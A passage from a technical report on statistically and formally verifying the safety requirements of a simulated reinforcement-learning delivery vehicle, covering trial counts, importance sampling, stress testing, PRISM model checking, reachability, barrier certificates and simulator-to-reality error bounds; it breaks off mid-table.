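SR2 is harder to assess, because an interval for an average depends on how much the trials vary, and Imrie and colleagues report no standard deviation. If it were 30 timesteps, the interval would be 12.9 to 18.1 with random starts and 19.8 to 27.2 near the obstacle, so even the true average near the obstacle might be within the limit of 20. However, the failure near the obstacle is certain under the strict reading of SR2, which forbids any mission with more than 20 timesteps in the zones. The 250 trials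 near the obstacle total 5,870 timesteps in the zones, and the total would be at most 5,000 if every trial had stayed within the limit. Since no trial can last longer than 250 timesteps, at least four must have exceeded the limit.

More trials would narrow the intervals, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of trials. An evaluator who observed an arrival rate of 60.8% would need about 10,000 trials to conclude, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 60%. With that many trials, a policy with a true rate of 60.8% would still pass only about half the time, because its observed rate is as likely to fall below 60.8% as above it. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 23,000 trials.

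A policy that exceeds the requirement by a wide margin needs far fewer trials to verify. With a true arrival rate of 65%, about 580 trials give it an 80% chance of passing, and with 70%, about 140 are enough. The vehicle's simulator could probably have handled a larger test. The verification team ran another 5,000 trials to build a model for formal checking, and counting the arrivals in those would have given an interval of about ±1.4 percentage points.

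### When failures are rare

The limit in SR3 is loose enough for a few hundred trials to test it. Much stricter limits are necessary when a failure could kill someone, and a good policy may then get through the whole test without failing. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

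p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no collisions, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the collision rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 trials without a collision, a limit of 1% takes about 300, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. A single collision raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 4.7 million trials to show that the rate is below one in a million.

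The policy's true failure rate also has to be far below the limit for the policy to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is one in a million and the true rate is half that, the policy has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. If the true rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

A result of zero failures can therefore be very uninformative. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering, with a true failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. Of 30 independent simulations with 4,000 samples each, 29 had no failures, which would suggest a failure probability of zero. For those 29, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5 in 10,000, which is correct but 50 times the true value.

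Whether repeated trials are practical depends on how fast the simulator runs. On one processor, three million trials take three and a half days if each lasts a tenth of a second, but more than five and a half years if each lasts a minute.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for it. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, set out the method for systems that act over many timesteps. Let p(τ) be the probability of an episode τ under the ordinary scenario distribution. The testers choose a second distribution q(τ), called the *proposal*, which produces dangerous episodes more often. They draw N episodes from the proposal and give each a weight

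w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by N.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the vehicle's missions has a hard start, and that the vehicle collides on 10% of those and never on the others. The true collision rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary trials would produce one collision on average. The testers instead use hard starts in half of their trials, which gives each hard start a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 trials they can expect 5,000 hard starts and 500 collisions. The estimated rate is then 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000, but it is much more precise because it is based on about 500 collisions instead of about one.

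The method works badly when the testers are wrong about where the failures are. An easy start in this example has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the vehicle occasionally collides after an easy start, one such collision in the test adds 2 in 10,000 to the estimate and triples it. The extreme form of this problem is *under-coverage*, in which the proposal rarely produces some kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, describes how under-coverage leads to enormous weights and unstable estimates.

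Long episodes make the weights harder to control. If testers choose a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind, at every timestep, the weight is the product of the ratios for all timesteps:

w(τ) = d(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁) × d(x₂ | s₂)/q(x₂ | s₂) × …

d is the ordinary probability of a disturbance in state s, and q is its probability under the proposal distribution. A ratio of only 1.1 at each of 250 timesteps gives a weight of about 22 billion.

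Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose disturbances based on the current state. The network starts by imitating ordinary disturbances. In each round, the program uses the current network to simulate new episodes and compares each with one kept from earlier rounds. It tends to keep whichever is more representative of likely failures, then retrains the network on the kept episodes. Actual failures are too rare to learn from at first, so near misses also count to some extent. The final estimate uses the weighted episodes from every round.

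The tests used four simulated systems that each fail between about 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs. Each method made ten attempts to estimate the failure probability, with 50,000 samples per attempt. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the reference failure probability. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, also adapts its proposal distribution over several rounds, but in these tests that distribution did not depend on the system's current state.

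| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary trials | Cross-entropy method | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1.96 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.90 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The improvement is large. The reference values come from 10 million ordinary runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 196 failures, which gives a standard error of 7%, so an error of 6% is about the smallest this experiment can measure.

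The pendulum also shows how importance sampling can mislead. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way and missed failures in the other direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, so testers who repeated the procedure to check it would have got similar estimates of about half the true risk. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports the same kind of error in an example with three failure regions, where a proposal distribution that did not cover the third gave a biased estimate.

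One remedy is to draw a fixed share of the trials from the ordinary distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does for language models. If that share is λ, no weight can exceed 1/λ, so a share of 10% limits the weights to 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a finite-sample guarantee. But no such technique removes the need to find the failures. If the proposal never produces some kind of failure, only the ordinary trials can reveal it. With 10,000 trials and a share of 10%, about 1,000 trials are ordinary, so the rule of three limits the probability of an undiscovered kind of failure only to about 0.3%.

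### A recent test on a walking robot

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) uses importance sampling to test a four-legged robot whose walking policy came from reinforcement learning. The simulated robot has to cross uneven ground without falling, hitting its body or thighs hard, getting stuck or running out of time. The original policy failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, or about once every 2,800. Ordinary testing would therefore take about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures, the number that gives a standard error of 10% of the estimated failure rate.

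He and colleagues trained a small network to estimate which bumps and hollows were most likely to make the robot fail. As the robot walked, the test program chose from 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height, favouring those with a high estimated risk, and recorded the weights. The original policy would have failed about 43 times in about 120,000 ordinary episodes. In the weighted test, it failed at least 681 times, which is the number of its failed episodes that an improved version completed. The improved version's estimated failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000, 59% lower than the original's.

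The improved version uses a specialist policy on dangerous ground and the original policy elsewhere. The same risk network selected the training situations, decided when the specialist should take over and chose the test situations. He and colleagues mention this as a convenience, but it weakens the independence called for in AMLAS. If the network underestimates one kind of danger, the specialist rarely trains on it, the robot may not switch to the specialist when that danger arises, and the test seldom includes it. A separate team with its own risk model would be more likely to notice the underestimated danger. The reported confidence intervals don't account for this problem, since He and colleagues calculate them for a fixed proposal and exclude uncertainty in the risk network.

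Uneven weights also make the trials less informative. For 50 weighted trials with a physical robot arm, He and colleagues calculated an *effective sample size* of 12.44, using the formula (Σw)²/Σw². This means the 50 trials were roughly as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. The comparison is rough because the precision of a failure estimate also depends on which trials failed.

### Adaptive stress testing

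Engineers sometimes want to know how a system is most likely to fail before they ask how often it fails. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that *adaptive stress testing* treats the search for this failure as a reinforcement learning problem. A second agent, the adversary, chooses a disturbance at each timestep. The simulator applies it, moves the system to its next state and checks whether a failure has occurred. The adversary earns a high reward for causing a failure through probable disturbances. Typically, it receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability and a large penalty if the episode ends safely. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely path to failure.

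Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to look for the most likely flight paths that lead to a mid-air collision. For the delivery vehicle, the adversary might add noise to the range sensors or make a wheel slip. RL-STPA's tests also add disturbances, but the analysts choose the wind and noise levels. An adversary can find a harmful sequence that no analyst would think of, such as a slight sensor error just before a turn and then a wheel slip during the turn.

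The failure rate is the total probability of every path to a collision, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. If that path has a probability of one in a billion and there are 10,000 paths of similar probability, the total is one in 100,000. Delecki and colleagues note that searches for the most likely path tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the system is safe, because the adversary may have learned badly.

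*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes how to test policies that almost never fail. Its method builds on adaptive random testing, which assumes that failures cluster and so picks new tests far from those the policy has already passed. The paper's method also uses the locations of known failures and concentrates on more difficult tasks. This can save many trials, but the share of trials that fail overstates the failure rate in operation unless the testers weight the results, as in importance sampling.

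A sensible order is to search for failures first, use the results to design a proposal distribution, and then estimate the probability of failure with new trials. Testers can estimate moderate failure rates, such as the vehicle's, directly from ordinary trials.

### Requirements with a confidence level

SR1 requires a success rate of 60% but sets no confidence level, so Imrie and colleagues could treat 60.2% as a pass. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) includes both a success probability and a confidence level in the requirement. In one example, an agent must satisfy its safety rule with a probability of at least 0.85, and the verifier must be at least 98% confident that it does. More testing can reduce the verifier's uncertainty, but not the chance in the environment that the 0.85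 allows for.

They calculate the confidence with Bayes' rule. Before any trials, they treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s satisfactory episodes and v violations, their belief about the true rate follows a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, which narrows as trials accumulate. The confidence is the share of this distribution above the required rate. The calculation gives the following figures for the vehicle's results, with 7.56% taken as 76 collisions.

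| Test | Confidence in SR1 | Confidence in SR3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, random starts | 55% | Over 99% |
| Verification, random starts | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| Verification, near the obstacle | 22% | 88% |

If SR1 and SR3 had required 98% confidence, the vehicle would have passed SR3 with random starts, and every other verification result would have been inconclusive. These results would be more useful to a decision-maker than a pass at 60.8% confidence.

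The figures depend on the initial belief. An engineer who has tested ten similar vehicles might reasonably start from a more favourable belief and need fewer trials, but would then have to justify in the safety case using evidence from those other vehicles. For rare failures, a uniform initial belief does not reduce the number of trials needed, because with no failures in n trials it gives almost exactly the same bound as the rule of three.

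Belzner and Wirsing's procedure also lets the verifier stop early. After each episode, it updates the counts and the confidence. It accepts the policy once the confidence that the policy meets the requirement reaches the required level, and rejects it once the confidence that the policy violates the requirement reaches that level. With a required rate of 0.9 and a required confidence of 0.98, the procedure accepts a policy whose first 37 episodes are all satisfactory.

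As printed, however, the procedure can reject a good policy after a single episode. If the required success rate is 0.9, the uniform starting belief already gives a 90% probability that the policy falls short. A violation in the first episode raises this to 99%, and the procedure stops. A policy that satisfies the rule in 95% of episodes therefore has a 5% chance of immediate rejection, although Belzner and Wirsing want at most 2% of results to be wrong in either direction. Bayesian confidence is correct on average over all the success rates that the starting belief allows, most of which are below 0.9, so it does not limit the error for a particular good policy. Requiring a minimum number of episodes before rejection would remove this flaw.

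An older method, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, controls such errors more directly. Suppose the testers want to accept a policy with a collision rate of 5% and reject one with a rate of 10%, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. They keep a running score of how much better a 10% rate fits the results than a 5% rate. Each collision adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, and each trial without one adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. They reject the policy if the score reaches 2.94 and accept it if the score falls to −2.94. A policy with no collisions passes after 55 trials, and each collision adds about 13 to the number of collision-free trials needed to pass. If the true rate is 5%, the test takes about 160 trials on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 290. The testers have to choose the rule before they start. If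 they check an ordinary confidence interval after every trial and stop when it looks favourable, they will pass too many bad policies.

Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training. While it is below the required level, their learning program only reduces violations. Once it is above that level, the program gives increasing weight to reward. They tried this on an agent that must follow a randomly moving particle closely without touching it too often, with a required rate of 0.85. After 60,000 training episodes, just over 85% of episodes were satisfactory, so the agent used nearly all the risk it was allowed. They warn that the confidence during training is unreliable because the policy keeps changing while the counts accumulate. They therefore also verified fixed versions of the policy separately, with up to 1,000 episodes each.

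This separate verification takes many episodes when a policy has been trained to perform only just above its limit. If the agent satisfies its rule in 86% of episodes, showing with 98% confidence that the rate is above 85% typically takes more than 5,000 episodes. Developers can avoid the problem by training for a stricter limit than the one the verifiers will test.

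## Checking the requirement with formal methods

Trials estimate a failure rate by counting failures. *Formal verification* instead analyses a mathematical model of the system, and its result covers every run the model allows, including runs too rare to turn up in a test. The model has to be accurate but simple enough to analyse, which is difficult when a neural network drives the vehicle.

Imrie and colleagues added a formal method, *probabilistic model checking*, to their verification plan, using the program PRISM. According to the PRISM manual, the user builds a precise mathematical model and writes the properties of interest in temporal logic, and the program checks the model against them.

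### A chain with four states

The model is usually a *Markov chain*, a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other state. These probabilities may depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. Here is an invented chain for a much simplified vehicle:

| Current state | Next: open ground | Next: unsafe zone | Next: goal | Next: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
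| Open ground | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe zone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The goal and a collision both end the mission. Let x be the probability that a vehicle on open ground eventually collides, and y the same probability for a vehicle in a zone. From open ground, the vehicle collides at once with probability 0.1, or enters a zone with probability 0.3 and then collides with probability y. The same reasoning for the zone gives a second equation:

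x = 0.1 + 0.3y

y = 0.1 + 0.5x + 0.4y

The solution is x = 0.2 and y = 1/3. A mission that starts on open ground ends in a collision 20% of the time, although the risk at any single step is 10%. The 20% includes missions that go in and out of zones any number of times. TU Graz's lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking PCTL and MDPs* (2025) also use this method of solving linear equations, and PRISM can apply it to far larger chains.

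The same method gives the average time spent in the zones. If v is the expected number of steps spent in zones when starting from open ground, and w is the expected number when starting inside a zone, then v = 0.3w and w = 1 + 0.5v + 0.4w, so v is about 0.67 steps.

### Probabilistic computation tree logic

Signal temporal logic, described earlier, judges one run at a time. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) sets limits on the probability of an event across all runs of a model. SR3, for example, becomes

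P ≤ 0.1 [ F collision ]

where F means "eventually". The operator U means "until", so P ≥ 0.6 [ not in a zone U goal ] requires a probability of at least 0.6 that the vehicle reaches the goal without entering a zone on the way. If the user replaces the limit with "=?", PRISM reports the probability itself. The four-state chain has a 0.8 probability of reaching the goal and a 0.2 probability of a collision, so it satisfies SR1 and violates SR3.

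Another operator, R, computes expected totals. PRISM calls these totals "rewards", but they are separate from the reward used in training. To find the average time spent in unsafe zones, an analyst assigns a reward of 1 to each timestep in an unsafe zone.

### The vehicle's Markov model

The real vehicle has continuous positions and a policy with 48 inputs, so Imrie and colleagues used an *abstraction*, a simpler model that merges many real situations into one state. Each state consists of the mission status, the remaining energy, the distance to the obstacle and the distance to the unsafe zones. The mission status records whether the vehicle is travelling outside the unsafe zones, is travelling inside one, has collided or has arrived.

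The verification team ran 5,000 trials to estimate the transition probabilities. For example, if the vehicle was in a certain state 40 times and collided at the next timestep in 2 of them, the natural estimate of the probability of that collision is 5%. PRISM then computed the results below, shown next to those of the 500 ordinary verification trials.

| | Model checking | 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
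| Arrived with energy left | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 17.52 | 15.51 |

PRISM's arithmetic is exact or nearly so, but its inputs are estimates, so the results have the sampling error of the 5,000 trials. If each trial is treated as a success or failure, the 95% confidence intervals are about 59.0% to 61.8% for arrival and 5.2% to 6.4% for collisions. The results therefore strongly support SR3 but do not settle SR1, because a policy that arrives on exactly 60% of missions would have about a 28% chance of doing at least this well in 5,000 trials.

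A simple count of the trials may give the same three results. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 trials pass through some state and 50 of them collide at the next timestep. In the model, the probability of reaching this state is one fifth and the probability of a collision from it is one twentieth, so it contributes 1% to the collision probability. Those 50 trials are also 1% of the 5,000. The two methods agree in this way for every state if the team used plain frequencies and ran each trial to its end. PRISM's 60.4% would then be 3,020 arrivals in 5,000 trials, and 17.52 would be the average zone time in those trials. The gap between 17.52 and 15.51 would be a difference between two samples, which chance could explain if zone time has a standard deviation of about 30 timesteps.

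A model is more useful for questions about events that nobody counted during the trials. Imrie and colleagues suggest that it could show, for example, that the vehicle tends to stay close to objects along a particular route. Such answers depend on the Markov assumption, but the vehicle's states leave out its position, heading and distance from the goal. A vehicle 0.15 metres from the obstacle and driving towards it can be in the same state as one driving away, and the model then gives both the same chance of a collision.

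The omissions also affect the stricter version of SR2, which limits the probability of 20 or more timesteps in the zones. For example, if vehicles stay in a zone for 20 timesteps on average, a simple chain with one zone and no energy count gives them a 1 in 20 chance of leaving at each timestep. The chain's probability of a stay of at least 20 timesteps is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The true probability would be 100% if every stay lasted exactly 20 timesteps, but 10% if nine stays in ten lasted 2 timesteps and the tenth lasted 182, even though the average is 20 in both cases. Engineers can avoid this error by adding a running count of zone time to the state, as with signal temporal logic.

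Adding detail to the state leaves less data for each state. With ten intervals for each distance, 250 energy levels and two statuses for a travelling vehicle, the model has 50,000 non-final states. The reported results suggest that a trial lasts about 140 timesteps on average, so 5,000 trials supply about 700,000 transitions, or an average of 14 per state. Adding heading, divided into eight directions, would reduce that average to below two. Imrie and colleagues want engineers to assess whether an abstraction still captures the important elements of the system, but they do not report such an assessment for the vehicle.

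Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, built a similar chain for a wheeled robot trained with the same algorithm as the vehicle. Their states are levels of risk. The risk is negligible when the robot is more than 3 metres from the nearest obstacle, and rises as it gets closer. They could therefore calculate how quickly the robot recovers from a risky position, which a collision count would not show. They point to a method for calculating confidence intervals, but instead ran enough trials for the results to converge. Convergence is good evidence against a large sampling error, but not against an abstraction error, because more trials cannot restore information that the states leave out.

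Their model also ends a mission with the same probability at every step, one divided by the average mission length in steps. If every real mission took 100 steps, 37% of the missions in the model would last more than 100 steps.

### The printed formulas

Imrie and colleagues number the mission statuses from 0 to 3. They define status 2 as a collision and status 3 as arrival at the goal, but the formulas use 2 for arrival and 3 for a collision.

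| Formula as printed | Literal meaning | Form that matches the intention |
|---|---|---|
| P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6 | Collide with a probability of at least 0.6 | P ≥ 0.6 [ F goal ] |
| P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1 | Arrive with a probability of at most 0.1 | P ≤ 0.1 [ F collision ] |
| R unsafe [ U m = 2 ] | Incomplete, with no limit | R unsafe ≤ 20 [ F mission over ] |

As written, the first two formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least six in ten missions and arrive on at most one in ten. The tested vehicle would fail both requirements, even though a vehicle that always drove into the obstacle would meet them. The published arrival rate is 60.4%, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the program the team ran.

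A reviewer could catch such an error by running the formulas on a case with a known answer, such as the deliberately bad vehicle. Computing the probability as well as a pass or fail result would also help, because swapped labels would have produced an arrival rate of 5.8% instead of the 60.8% seen in the trials. Names are safer than numbers, and examples in PRISM's manual page *Reward-based properties* use labels such as "goal".

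The status definitions have another ambiguity. Status 0 requires only that the vehicle has not reached the goal, which is also true when it is in a zone or has just collided. A program that checked the conditions in the printed order and stopped at the first match would never record a collision.

The printed probability formulas also lack the operator F. PRISM's *The P operator* gives the correct form as P<0.1 [ F z>2 ], which requires the probability that z is eventually greater than 2 to be below 0.1. Without F, the condition applies only to the current state. The vehicle has neither arrived nor collided at the start of a mission, so the probabilities of arrival and collision would both be zero.

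The formula for unsafe zones has no limit, so it gives the average time but cannot test SR2. The U operator also needs a condition on each side, and the left one is missing here. A query for the expected zone time before arrival would have returned infinity in PRISM, because the vehicle does not always arrive. PRISM's developers chose this rule because a run that never reaches its target often goes on accumulating reward forever. The finite result of 17.52 must therefore come from some other property, perhaps the time until the mission ends in any way, which is certain to happen because the energy eventually runs out. A limit of 20 on this quantity would still test only the average. The stricter SR2 would be P ≤ p [ F count ≥ 20 ], where "count" is the running total of timesteps in the zones.

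### Models that allow for their own uncertainty

Badings (2025) develops verification methods for Markov models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. One version assumes only that each unknown value lies in a certain set and checks whether a guarantee holds in the worst case. The other assumes a probability distribution over the unknown values.

The four-state chain gives a small example of the worst-case version. Suppose the engineers know only that the probability of a collision from inside a zone is between 0.05 and 0.15, and that the probability of staying in the zone changes so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The probability of a collision from open ground is then between 17.5% and 22%. Engineers should compare the 22% with the limit.

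This accounts for sampling error but not for the differences between situations that an abstraction merges. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes MOSAIC, an earlier method by Bacci and Parker that analyses the neural network itself and builds a finite model in which one merged state can have several possible behaviours. MOSAIC uses the worst of these behaviours to bound the failure probability, whereas the vehicle's model averages them. The bound requires a model of how the physical system moves, and it can be too pessimistic to be useful if the merged states are large.

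In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete abstraction can faithfully represent a robot's environment. The number of states also grows very rapidly with the number of variables. Researchers have therefore paid more attention to methods that scale better.

### Guarantees from whole runs

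If the team has no trustworthy model of the states, it can verify a temporal-logic requirement from complete runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2023) does this for a mobile robot that must reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. Whenever the predicted paths of the robot and the obstacle come within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second, the robot must turn in a prescribed direction.

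Their method starts with a conventional controller that is already safe. They add small random changes to its commands and check that it still follows the rule. A reinforcement learning agent then learns to make changes of the same size to reach the goal faster, and they verify the result again. For each verification, they draw N random starting states, run the system from each, give every run a score and record the lowest. The guarantee is that at least a share 1 − ε of all runs would score as high as this minimum or higher, with confidence

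1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With N = 50 and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. The learned agent's lowest score was 0.221. A negative score would mean a violation, so Krasowski and colleagues could claim with 92.3% confidence that the agent follows the rule on at least 95% of runs.

The calculation is the same as for a series of trials without a failure. The temporal logic makes the rule precise but does not reduce the number of trials needed, and 95% confidence would take 59. Any violation scores −1, and every other run is scored on how near the goal it finished and how quickly, so the score of 0.221 is not a safety margin. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of the system's behaviour does not change over time, and it applies to starting states drawn from the same uniform distribution.

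Basing the result on the minimum would be too strict for the delivery vehicle. With a collision rate of 5.4%, 50 runs have a 94% chance of including at least one collision, in which case the method gives no guarantee.

Manganaris and colleagues describe another 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues that aims for a result covering every starting state. It builds a neural network that maps each starting state to the robustness score of the resulting run, then checks whether any starting state leads to a negative score. The survey also covers work up to 2024 that extends reachability analysis and barrier functions to systems with random behaviour.

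### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* checks a whole set of initial states at once. The analyst calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one timestep, and repeats this up to the end of the mission. If none of these sets contains a collision state, no run from the initial set can end in a collision. The analyst can also work backwards from the collision states to find the initial states that could lead to them.

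Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards an obstacle, and at each timestep its controller reduces the distance x by 0.2(x − 0.3). The new distance is 0.8x + 0.06, so the vehicle slows down as it approaches and never gets closer than 0.3 metres. If it starts between 1.0 and 1.1 metres away, it is between 0.86 and 0.94 metres away after one timestep, and between about 0.375 and 0.386 after ten.

An analysis that treats the controller separately gives a much wider range for the new distance. It uses the bounds on x (1.0 to 1.1) and on the movement (0.14 to 0.16), but not the fact that the larger movement belongs to the larger distance. It therefore puts the new distance between 0.84 and 0.96. The range grows by 20% at every timestep instead of shrinking by 20%. After ten timesteps it stretches from about 0.07 to 0.69 metres, and the analysis can no longer rule out a collision at 0.1 metres,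 although the vehicle is safe.

Early methods for neural networks had this problem because they represented the network's possible outputs as a box. According to Manganaris and colleagues, later tools either use more flexible shapes or approximate the network with a polynomial, which preserves more of the connection between input and output. An over-estimate can cause a false alarm, but it cannot make the analysis miss a real collision if the model of the vehicle is correct.

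A proof of this kind covers every start in the set, but SR3 permits some collisions, so engineers can meet it by proving safety for only some of the possible starts. If they prove that the vehicle cannot collide from starts that make up 93% of the scenario distribution, the collision probability is at most 7%, and SR3 holds without any trials. This works only if the simulator adds no randomness or the analysis covers every disturbance it can add.

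### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the system's state that is negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If engineers prove that B can never pass from negative to positive as the system moves, then a system that starts in a permitted state cannot reach an unsafe one, however long it runs. A step-by-step reachability calculation, by contrast, covers only the timesteps the analyst has computed.

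For the vehicle that slows down in front of the obstacle, B = 0.2 − x is enough. B is at most −0.8 at the start, where x is at least 1.0, and it is positive in a collision, where x is below 0.1. If x is at least 0.2, the next distance is at least 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.22, so B stays negative.

For a complicated system, nobody can guess such a function, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. Manganaris and colleagues warn that this network may not have the required properties, because training checks them only on a finite set of runs. Some methods therefore pass the trained network to a solver. The solver either proves the properties, which confirms the network as a certificate, or finds a state where they fail, which developers can use to improve the network.

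Barrier certificates suit SR3, which concerns a state to avoid. They do not show that the vehicle arrives, which SR1 requires, but a related tool, the Lyapunov function, can prove that a system eventually settles near a target. For SR2, the state would again need to include the running count.

### The size of systems that these methods can handle

Manganaris and colleagues report that methods that propagate sets of states have succeeded mostly in small, simulated tasks, such as simplified cars and quadrotor drones. These methods need a highly accurate model of the system's motion, usually one without randomness. Many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feed-forward networks. Research on the larger architectures used in current robots, such as transformers, is at an early stage.

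The delivery vehicle is simple by the standards of robotics, but it has many variables for an exact proof to cover. Its position, heading and wheel speeds take five numbers, the goal and the obstacle take four more, and the eight zones take sixteen, for a total of 25. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the states from which a system can stay safe under the worst disturbances, traditionally uses a grid with a dimension for each number. With 100 grid points per dimension, position and heading alone need a million points, and adding the obstacle's position raises this to ten billion. A neural network can approximate the result without a grid, but the approximation may be wrong for states that the training did not cover well. Verification also requires a model of the 48 sensor readings, because the policy acts on those rather than on the positions. Sun and colleagues verified a simulated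 flying robot with a laser range sensor in 2019, but they had to assume linear dynamics and a particular type of network.

A team could still analyse a small part of the problem, such as the vehicle's approach to the obstacle with no zones nearby, and rely on trials for the rest. The team could also check the policy while it operates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer prove which actions are safe under a model of the system and limit the learner to those actions. They add a monitor that compares each observed movement with the model. For example, the monitor for a car on a straight road checks whether the speed and position after each action match the equations of motion. If they do not, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try actions outside the verified set to get back to conditions the model describes.

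## Whether a result in the simulator holds in operation

The vehicle's results, whether from trials or from model checking, describe its policy in one simulator. A physical copy of the vehicle would run the same policy with real wheels and sensors on a real floor, and might arrive more or less often than the simulated 60.8% of the time. In the formula for the probability of an episode, the policy π stays the same outside the simulator, but the scenario distribution b and the transition probabilities T change. More simulated trials reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the simulator and operation.

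### How small errors add up over an episode

Engineers can bound the effect of the simulator's errors on any outcome if they know how far its transition probabilities are from the real ones. One measure is *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most e in total variation.

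Now imagine a simulated vehicle and a real one that start in the same state. If two distributions differ by e, it is possible to pair their random draws so that the results match with a probability of at least 1 − e. Two vehicles that are still in the same state therefore stay together for another step with at least that probability. Let dₜ be the probability that they have parted by step t. Then

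d₀ = 0 and dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + e

so after H steps the probability that they have parted is at most H × e. Until they part, exactly the same things happen to both, so for any event

|P(event in operation) − P(event in the simulator)| ≤ H × e

With H = 250 and e = 0.001, the difference can reach 0.25. A simulated arrival rate of 60% then guarantees only that the real rate is between 35% and 85%, and a simulated collision rate of 5.4% guarantees only that the real rate is below about 30%. For that collision result to guarantee SR3's limit of 10%, e could be at most 0.046/250, or about 1 in 5,400. If the real and simulated starting positions also have different distributions, the total variation between the two adds to the bound.

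The vehicles can diverge only while the episode is running, so engineers can replace H with the average length of a simulated episode. That average is about 140 timesteps for the vehicle, which narrows the range for a simulated result of 60% to 46–74%.

Even this range is usually too pessimistic, because the bound treats every difference between the simulator and reality as if it changed the outcome. If the real motors cut out for a single timestep with probability 0.001 per timestep, and the simulator omits this, then e is 0.001. But each cutout only delays the vehicle by a timestep, and successful missions end with plenty of energy to spare. If the motors instead fail permanently with the same probability, e is still 0.001, but about 22% of missions that would have lasted 250 timesteps now end early. The bound has to cover this second case, so it is far too wide for the first.

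Measuring e is also difficult. If the simulator always puts the vehicle at 1.000 metres and the real vehicle always stops at 1.001 metres, the two distributions do not overlap. Their total variation is then 1, the largest possible value, so the bound is useless even though the simulator is wrong by only a millimetre. Even if discrepancies are rare and obvious, showing that they occur less than once in 1,000 timesteps takes about 3,000 timesteps without one, by the rule of three. The engineers would need that many for each kind of state, or 150 million for the 50,000 states in the earlier estimate of the vehicle's Markov model. At 10 timesteps a second, that is 174 days of driving. The real vehicle's movement may also depend on things the simulator omits, such as tyre wear, so e can change from month to month.

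Measuring the outcome itself can be easier. If a physical vehicle arrived on 60 of 100 missions, the 95% confidence interval would be 50% to 69%, which is narrower than either range above and needs no estimate of e. This works for moderate rates such as the vehicle's, but not for failures too rare or too harmful to wait for.

### Relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance

AMLAS requires training data to be relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to a simulator, because it supplies the data the policy learns from. They don't give tests for these properties, but a team with a physical version of the vehicle could use the following.

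| Property | What it requires of the simulator | Possible test |
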